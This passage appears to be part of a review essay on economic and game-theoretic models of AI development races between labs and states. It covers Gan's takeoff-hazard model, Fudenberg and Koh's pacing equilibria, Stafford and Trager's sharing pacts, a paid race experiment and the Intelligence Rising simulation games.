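Gan measures the race in months. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does.

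Danger comes from both using powerful models and training stronger ones. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of it, at the 5% share, cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level.

Gan calls the net saving the value of a month, V = H′/τ, where H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, H′ is how much H rises with a little more research, and τ is how many months that research saves. If V is 1%, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.01.

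Now suppose three labs are level. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth B and one also wins a prize worth 3B, so each lab's expected payoff is 2B. In Gan's calibration, arriving a month early raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 35%. The extra 1.7 points are worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the lab's expected payoff. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%.

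The lab weighs this against the danger. Each lab's research accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so if one lab slows down alone, the hazard falls by only V/3. The lab accepts a month of delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which requires V to be at least about 8.3%.

For any number of labs, N, the same comparison is

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

and multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a race:

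V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake (one half in the example). A lab will slow down only if the value of a month exceeds the right side. For three labs, discounting contributes 0.25% to it, the hazard externality 0.5% and the contest for the prize 7.5%.

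Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. The hazard falls by the full V, no lab's odds of winning change, and the only loss is r. The labs are therefore jointly best off slowing down until V = r, or 0.25% a month.

In Gan's baseline, a month is worth less as labs slow down. Racing labs stop slowing at 8.3%, far sooner than they would under a common rule, and the difference in speed is very large.

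| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

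A research share of 0.06% is close to a pause. Capability still advances because computing power keeps doubling, so even a tiny share supports more research every year. For the same reason, modest restraint causes little delay, and halving the research share from 50% to 25% postpones arrival by only about four months.

The prize for speed causes most of the risk, although how much depends on the order in which one removes the causes. Without it, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. If labs kept competing but counted all the hazard that their own research adds, the risk would fall to 33%. Each cause makes the other worse, because a lab that ignores most of the danger will accept more of it to win.

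### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Most of this result follows from arithmetic. The careful lab removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard but doesn't directly reduce the other labs' shares. By Gan's formulas, the risk would still be 61% if the rivals didn't respond. Their response lowers it by another four percentage points, but they are still racing each other for the prize.

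When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. Each rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But with fewer serious contenders, the contest is also closer to even, which can make speed matter more. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. Rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of the business each lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs, and they speed up if it is less. In the three-lab baseline, the prize is exactly at this threshold, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on its rivals. A voluntary commitment to slow down therefore looks weaker in Gan's model than in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

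Gan reads the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, in the same way. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the risk by making labs do more for safety. But when Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%.

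The labs in this exercise devote no resources to serving customers, because revenue during the takeoff period does not count toward their payoffs. Real labs need that revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would offset new safety requirements by racing harder.

### Publishing every finding

Under Gan's ideal form of open source, all labs work from a single shared frontier, so they slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule.

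A lab that does more research moves every lab's arrival date forward by the same amount, so its chance of winning the prize stays at 1/N and there is no contest. Its research also adds to the danger, which now comes from the shared frontier, in the same proportion as it brings arrival forward. The harm and benefit of its extra research are each 1/N of what they would be if the whole industry did it. The lab therefore weighs V against r, the same comparison that would be used to set a common rule, and the hazard externality disappears too.

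Publication pools findings without pooling ownership. A merged project does something similar among its own teams, because a team that shares everything with another can't get ahead of it. But foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, can also read published findings, whereas a merged project can keep its findings secret from them.

A lab that publishes three months late gains a three-month head start, which partly restores the race. Keeping its best work private has the same effect. A lab in a close race would want to do both, so a publication requirement would need enforcement, much as a limit on development speed would.

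### What three stocks of chips would buy

Gan varies the number of labs but doesn't model a merger between them. The same equations can be used to calculate what a merger would make possible. The following figures were calculated from Gan's paper but don't appear in it.

Let m be the computing power that a project spends on research, as a multiple of what one racing lab spends. The takeoff period in months is then

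T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√m).

With m = 1, this gives 18 months. If three equal labs pool their chips in one project and keep the research share at 50%, m is 3 and the takeoff period falls to about 12.5 months. Tripling the chips shortens it by less than a third because, in this model, quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace at any given level of capability.

The project could instead keep to the 18-month schedule. It would then need only about 17% of its computing power for research, a third of the previous share, which would free a third of its total computing power for other uses.

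| Use of the pooled chips | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Research share stays at 50% | 12.5 months | 85% |
| Research share falls to 17%, freed chips serve customers | 18 months | 75% |
| Research share falls to 17%, freed chips go to safety | 18 months | 35% |

The same merger can therefore raise the risk by ten points or cut it by forty. (As in Gan's model, safety knowledge here depends on the share of computing power spent on safety. If it depended on the amount, a pooled project would learn faster and all three risks would be lower.)

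Pooling creates slack, and how the merged project uses it depends largely on its nearest outside rival. If a foreign project needs 16 months, the merged project can cut its research share to about 24% and still finish at the same time. If the foreign project needs 13 months, the merged project has to keep its research share at about 45%, which leaves almost none of the slack for safety.

The foreign project's speed also depends on the merged project's speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that slower American development would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If that is right, a merged project could slow down more without being overtaken than its foreign rival's current speed suggests, because slowing down would also slow the rival.

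Gan's condition for a race leads to a similar conclusion about the importance of rivals. Computing power affects the outcome only through how much of it labs choose to use for research. If every lab had 50% more chips, each would cut its research share by a third and reach transformative AI on the same date, unless that share was already at its upper limit. If three equal labs merged into two, development would therefore take 27.7 months and carry a 53% risk, whether or not the merged labs kept the extra chips.

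Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find instead that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. The results differ because a lab in Gan's model can give spare computing power to customers at no cost, whereas firms in the other model can use it only for speed and safety.

By the same reasoning, a single American project facing one foreign project of equal strength is still in a two-lab race. The risk is 53% in Gan's baseline, compared with 6% under a common rule that binds both projects. The 53% figure may be too low here, because Gan's labs compete for a commercial prize, and governments that fear each other's success would have more to gain from speed.

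### What the numbers rest on

The AI Futures Project gives its 75% risk "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also takes the 18 months and the three companies from this example. In it, the project supposes that assessors who capped each company's risk could reduce the 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan uses the 40% figure to estimate how effective safety research is.

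Gan also set κ without data on real labs, by assuming that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and then picking the κ that makes this an equilibrium. The model therefore cannot be evidence that labs race this hard. It does show that discounting and the hazard externality, which together make up only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, could not explain such a race without a large reward for being first.

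When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%. But the hurdle for racing labs drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and the contest explains 44% of the gap between racing and a common rule, down from 65%, averaged over the two orders of removal. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a risk of 5% to 10%, although those questions are not about a full-speed takeoff.

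The effect of the number of labs also depends on how a model assigns hazard to them. Gan divides one fixed hazard among the labs, so an extra lab makes the others race harder but adds no danger of its own. If each lab instead carries a fixed hazard, extra labs may lead each one to slow down, although the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates. Mergers look better under this second assumption, since replacing three labs with one would cut a 75% risk to 37% even if the pace of development stayed the same.

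The common rule in the model is also based only on the labs' interests. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the rest of the world, which would justify more caution, and what customers would lose by waiting years for better AI, which would justify less. Like the teams in the 2013 model, each lab chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what its rivals do later.

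## Models of restraint that lasts over time

The models so far leave out restraint that depends on what rivals do, but heads of AI companies talk about slowing down in these terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote him in *Racing to Ruin* and use two models to study when firms in this position can hold back without a government forcing them to.

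### A safety threshold that moves

In the more recent paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1 and a pause adds nothing.

The safety threshold represents how much capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and institutions. It rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard of disaster, which may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

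A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on who is ahead:

- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race.
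- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead chooses when to stop and wait for its rival. It may do so immediately, after racing a little further, or never.

### When pacing is stable

Suppose that time runs in years, g is 0.5, α − β is 0.06, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 6% a year. If both pace, profits grow by 3% a year and there is no danger. Racing therefore buys an extra 3% of growth a year at the price of the hazard, and pacing together is worth more than racing together once the hazard passes

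(1 − g)(α − β) = 3% a year.

This compares what the firms get if both pace with what they get if both race. It doesn't show that either firm would stick to pacing, which depends on what the firm could gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem addresses this with a stronger form of Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy, whatever position the two have reached.

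With a constant hazard, the theorem has two cut-offs. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the racing strategy is an equilibrium and no equilibrium of this kind keeps level firms on the threshold forever. Between the two cut-offs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is. Calculating the upper cut-off requires a value only for α. If α is 0.10, which makes β 0.04, the upper cut-off is 5%. The table uses these invented numbers and a discount rate of 10% to show each firm's value in years of its present profit.

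| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 4% a year | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% a year | 10.0 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

At 2%, either firm can break away and be sure of at least the 16.7 it would get from a joint race, because its rival can't get ahead of it and the danger is no greater than if both had raced.

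At 4%, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. If the firms are level and only one slows down, the danger doesn't fall, because it depends only on the firm in front. A firm with a lead can lower the danger by slowing, but only until its rival catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh work through such a case with different numbers. A firm that is slightly ahead of its rival and exactly on the threshold gets 0.345 per unit of its present profit if it races immediately, but only 0.340 if it waits for its rival and the two then race. By the same formulas, it would get 0.370 if it waited and the two then paced together. Whether the firm gains from restraint therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do afterwards. Roussel and colleagues found a similar zone, in which each state does what it expects the other to do, but the states in their model choose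 only once and so cannot build trust by waiting.

When the hazard is 6%, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. Running for a year at speed g instead of full speed reduces its later profit by about (1 − g)α, or 5%, but avoids the 6% hazard.

The firms can also use a threat called a grim trigger, in which both pace until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever. If the hazard stays below the upper cut-off and pacing is worth more to level firms than racing, this threat keeps them on the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that it works for a wide range of profit functions beyond the one in the example.

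### When restraint comes too late

Firms already well above the threshold may refuse to pause until safety catches up, because their profits don't grow during the pause and the hazard continues. With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 4%, two firms that are level will pause if safety can catch up within about two years. If it would take longer, they race forever, although that makes disaster certain eventually. At a hazard of 6%, they would be willing to wait nearly five years.

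Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms that pace give up less growth. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cut-off from 3% to 1.2% and the other from 5% to 2%. Rivals that pooled only their safety research might get this benefit without a merger. But the threshold in the model rises without any firm paying for it, so the model can't be used to predict whether rivals would fund such research.

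In the model, both firms also know where the threshold is and the size of the hazard, but real developers disagree about both. In the example, a firm that believed the hazard was 2% would want to race, and one that believed it was 6% would want to pace. Fudenberg and Koh don't model a race between two such firms.

Firms that cooperate do not always choose safety. If α is high enough, two firms can both do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

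### What a rival can't see

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps a new AI model internal for a fixed lag, L, before its rival can observe it. The AI model earns money and creates danger only after that lag.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but the cheater keeps its lead and the extra profit from it until disaster strikes. A longer lag gives the cheater a larger lead, and once the lag is long enough, the threat of a race no longer deters cheating.

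The limit depends heavily on how much each firm loses when the other advances. In the example with a 4% hazard, the limit is about nine years by the paper's formulas, far longer than any company keeps a model to itself. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.24, the difference between them is still 0.06, but each firm loses much more, and the limit drops to about 14 months. The limit is also short when pacing is only slightly better than racing. With the original α and β and a hazard of 3.2%, it is about 18 months.

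Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and can survive any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper one. Racing together is also possible at any lag, so even when transparency makes restraint possible, it doesn't guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This would support the pacing that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for in September 2026. However, the assumption that unreleased models are harmless is a weak point, because a model can cause an accident during training or testing.

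In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never start again and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops gives up profit long before its rival responds. If the delay tends to be short, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

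The result also depends on how much each firm trusts the other not to be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. With a lot of trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm then does better by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping first. Much faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile again.

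### Why knowledge was dangerous in the older model

Most of these results favour openness, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the danger and never lowers it. The findings differ partly because teams in their model act only once, so they can use news about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that act repeatedly can also respond to what a rival does, and the prospect of that response deters cheating.

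It also comes from how the prize is awarded. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) traces the harm in the older model to the assumptions that teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other and that doing slightly more guarantees the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no finishing line and a small lead brings only slightly more profit, so firms don't suddenly rush when they discover that a rival is close.

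Which model fits AI better therefore depends on what transformative AI would be like. If its benefits arrive gradually and developers can check on each other, openness should help. The older warning would apply if one project could suddenly win everything and everyone knew what the last step was, but Stafford and Trager doubt that anyone yet knows that step.

### A pause between unequal states

Fudenberg and Koh's lag stays the same however long the restraint lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a pause between states gets harder to keep over time. In the paper's example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop developing more capable AI. The follower has been getting 81% of its progress from findings that spread from the leader. It gains less from these findings as it gets closer, so if only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months,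 not six, to catch up.

Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so by the 24th month a follower that secretly broke the agreement could reach the leader's level in 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to detect a breach and respond, so deterring one takes more monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after nearly 19 months of pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the worthwhile pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

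A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months. A follower that pooled its national resources could therefore make a pause harder to agree on, even if it did not plan to cheat. Gan presents all these figures as illustrations, not estimates.

### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use a model to explain why a capable laggard may gamble against a bitter enemy. In the model, two states' knowledge of a technology rises by chance from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from level 2 upwards, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but at a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both states. At level 3, the technology always works and is completely safe.

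A state at level 1 has only a crude version, which it barely understands. It may use that version anyway, because a rival at level 2 could win while it waits. Once the state reaches level 2, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. The leader may also take more risk to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

If the laggard waits instead, the danger rises when it catches up, because both states then have something worth deploying. Stafford and colleagues mention that other countries could help the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead, but they are wary of both and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, less enmity never increases the risk.

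### When safer technology leads to bolder use

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire by lowering the risk enough that states no longer hold back. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster each time a state deploys it, both states immediately deploy the best version they have. Above about 20%, both can hold back while one is ahead, and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level.

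Suppose that researchers cut the risk of the powerful version from 22% to 15%. In the model, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%, because states that would have waited now deploy. These two totals are not in the paper but follow from its set-up if we take the safest equilibrium in each case. Further reductions in the version's risk do lower the chance of disaster, because the states are already using everything they have.

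This effect matters less between bitter enemies, who may deploy their most powerful versions anyway. It is a reason for caution about sharing small safety advances between moderately hostile states, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait until they can make the technology much safer. But the size of the jump depends on the invented numbers and on the assumption that patient states will eventually reach a version with no risk. States have less reason to wait if they will never reach one.

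### Sharing findings in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager consider a bargain in which rivals share some findings but keep their projects separate. In their model, a leader and a laggard both do research on basic AI, which brings immediate benefits but sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, by which they mean a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation between states.

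Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older finding, so the gap between them never changes. The leader keeps the final discovery for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends and both return to competing.

The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new designs.

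Whether the leader and the laggard keep the pact depends on how far apart they are. If basic AI brings small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up racing, sometimes even without a pact. If the benefits are larger, the laggard will always race unless it gets something in return, which the leader will offer only if it fears being overtaken. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. When it is one behind, the laggard prefers to race, and when it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing. If the benefits of basic AI are very large, the pact fails whatever the gap.

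The pact can require high stakes. When Stafford and Trager lower the cost of losing in this example from four times the cost of research to just the cost of research, the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything, whatever the size of the gap.

Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing works, though in other cases only cash works. A leader that pays but doesn't share gets further ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before that point. The leader foresees that too, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

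The pact can survive some secrecy. Even if the laggard can do research in secret, it may choose not to when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers instead. But the leader may have nothing new to share after a run of bad luck, and the laggard can't tell this apart from cheating.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built a bomb within a decade, and the United States and the Soviet Union added the promise after these states objected to the first draft. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could make them. Protection by nuclear-armed allies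 also helps explain why so few have them. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek the bomb.

The treaty also required less than an AI pact would. The two superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so no other state could hope to be first. A country that accepted the AI pact would be letting its rival win a race that was still open. It would also have to trust the rival with the most dangerous step, a risk that Stafford and Trager's model leaves out by assuming that transformative AI never goes wrong. The pact could ease the pressure on the leader to hurry, but it would not require the leader to use the extra time for safety.

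## Experiments and simulation games

Models of lasting restraint assume that developers respond to what their rivals do and to how dangerous the technology is. Researchers can test whether people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of volunteers to race each other in a game adapted from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019).

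### The race game behind the experiment

In the original game, developers need a fixed number of steps to reach supremacy in some field of AI. A safe developer takes one step per round and pays for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves s times as fast. Every round brings in some revenue, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that is always unsafe suffers a setback with probability p and loses what it has gained, while one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

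Armstrong and colleagues worked out what perfectly rational teams would do. Han and colleagues instead simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, to see which strategies spread.

When the prize is large and can be won soon, the revenue earned along the way hardly matters. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5) and suffer a setback with probability p. Two safe developers would split the prize, as would two unsafe ones, but the unsafe pair would finish in two thirds of the time, so their gain per round would be 1.5 times as large if they avoided a setback. Two safe developers are therefore better off than two unsafe ones when 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, or when p is above about 33%.

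Safety needs a higher risk than that to spread by imitation. Take a developer whose rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the developer is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of a quarter. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize or half of it, an average of three quarters, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Safety spreads when

1/4 > 1.5 × 3/4 × (1 − p),

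which requires p to be above 78%. For any speed, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

When the risk from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, developers would all gain from being safe, but they all become unsafe by imitating one another. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation in this range. Below 33%, they think regulation would do harm, because developers earn more when all are unsafe than when all are safe. But they measure welfare only by the developers' own gains, so the result has little bearing on a technology that could hurt bystanders.

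Some developers in the game start by acting safely and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, this strategy doesn't change the thresholds, because a rival that gets ahead in the first round stays ahead. In a long race, where revenue matters more than the prize, these developers do well, especially if regulators rarely catch unsafe developers.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player represented a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI.

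In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 token, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 tokens more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

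The player who had gone furthest won 100 tokens, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Players who tied split the prize and both faced the risk. Losers always kept what they had earned.

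The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in tokens, if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

| Cap on risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At caps of both 60% and 90%, two players who always played Safe would earn far more than two who always played Unsafe. The 78% threshold lies between these caps, so the original game suggests that players would be mostly unsafe at 60% and mostly safe at 90%.

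### A higher risk made no difference

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that players would choose Unsafe less often under a 90% cap than under a 60% cap. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps.

The other registered prediction was that players' attitudes to risk would affect how they played. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip bets, ranging from a sure payment to a large gamble. The bet they picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

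Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap after seeing that players were not behaving as the model predicted. Under this cap, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that control for players' sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. These controls matter because the three versions ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference in Unsafe choices, but the averages and the regressions agree on the correct direction.

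The lack of a difference between the 60% and 90% caps doesn't prove that people ignore risk. It may be because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that move carries a 6.7% risk of a setback under the 60% cap and 10% under the 90% cap. The player can expect to earn about 103 tokens in the first case and 99 in the second, so the higher cap barely changes the incentive to play Unsafe.

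Even so, players took many more risks than theory predicts. In an updated model with four strategies, Fernández Domingos and Han find that unsafe behaviour almost disappears at a cap of 90% if simulated players reliably copy the most successful strategy. The model matches the real players only when it includes much more random behaviour.

### Copying a rival's unsafe move

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the findings need another experiment to confirm them. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs.

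The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the two fullest regressions, the coefficients are 0.64 and 0.61, so a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. These figures are for players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were in an average position in the race.

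Some of this may reflect differences between pairs. If both players in a pair happen to like taking chances, their moves will look related even if neither is responding to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a type of regression for studying risk attitudes that allows for such differences. With that type of regression, the coefficient falls to 0.28, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and just misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.057).

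Still, players could be expected to respond to each other to some degree. People often copy their partner's last move in experiments on repeated cooperation, and Fernández Domingos and Han regard their result as another example. The result gives some support to models in which restraint depends on what a rival does, and it also shows that copying can spread carelessness as easily as care.

### Whether falling behind drives unsafe choices

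The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one of the two fullest regressions, being a step further ahead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the effect is barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, which leaves out what the player did in the first round, the effect is smaller and not significant (p = 0.11).

Both estimates apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the same regressions show the opposite effect, with leaders somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, also show a slight effect in that direction, but it is not significant. The title therefore overstates the results, and one about copying rivals would have fitted them better.

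The rules also make it hard to tell why a player who was behind chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest the reason was fear of falling behind. But only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn an extra 1.4 tokens a round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. At the 90% cap, losing could pay better than winning. If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other starts with Safe and then copies the first player, after nine rounds the loser has 16.6 tokens for certain, while the winner can expect only 11.8. In a real race, a developer that is behind can still cause a disaster, and a government that fears its rival will not be content with second place.

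Every player in the experiment had exactly one rival, so the results can't show whether people take more risks with a rival than without one, or with five rivals than with two. Players could not talk, merge or share their progress, and a setback hurt only the winner. The experiment did record decisions by people with small amounts of real money at stake. A company board has far more to lose, but it also has lawyers, investors and months to think, and the data don't show how its choices would differ.

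### Playing governments and companies

Simulation games give players more of the choices that governments and companies have. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

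Each turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can do almost anything it can describe, from poaching researchers to blockading Taiwan, and can keep its actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams are racing to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

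The players knew more about the subject than most people. At least 39 of the games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and in at least ten, people already working in the field made up more than half the players. Four games were for AI companies, seven for think tanks or other non-profit organisations, and many of the rest for students. Another five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. About half the games were in Britain.

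### What the teams pooled

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The Chinese government and its company often planned their turns at the same table and behaved as one team without being told to. American government players spent the early turns trying to persuade the companies to work with them. Joint organisations tended to appear in the middle of the game, and nationalisations or public-private partnerships near the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no counts of mergers or nationalisations, but they report that direct competition between states, which often required nationalisation or a public-private partnership, occurred in "a large minority of games".

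Full nationalisation was rarer on the American side, where partnerships often left the company in control of whether to deploy its AI. Part of this difference came from the facilitators rather than the players. When an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators made the team pass extra tests for opposition in Congress or the courts, which may be realistic.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that nationalisation, especially when combined with an international agreement, gave teams the best chance of reaching a good outcome. Nationalisation solved the problem of coordinating companies within a country, but not the rivalry between countries. In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and these attacks sometimes ruined projects that had been very careful about safety. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology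 jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

Theft was among the most common events in all the games. Its success depended partly on dice, and a company and its government sometimes lost their secrets even after combining their cyber defences. Players who had led for most of the game could find in the last turn that a rival had stolen their work.

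A national merger that raised hostility between states could provoke such attacks and thefts. The facilitators came away more worried about war. They were also convinced that each side needs a credible promise that it will keep its independence if the other wins.

### Nobody chose to wait

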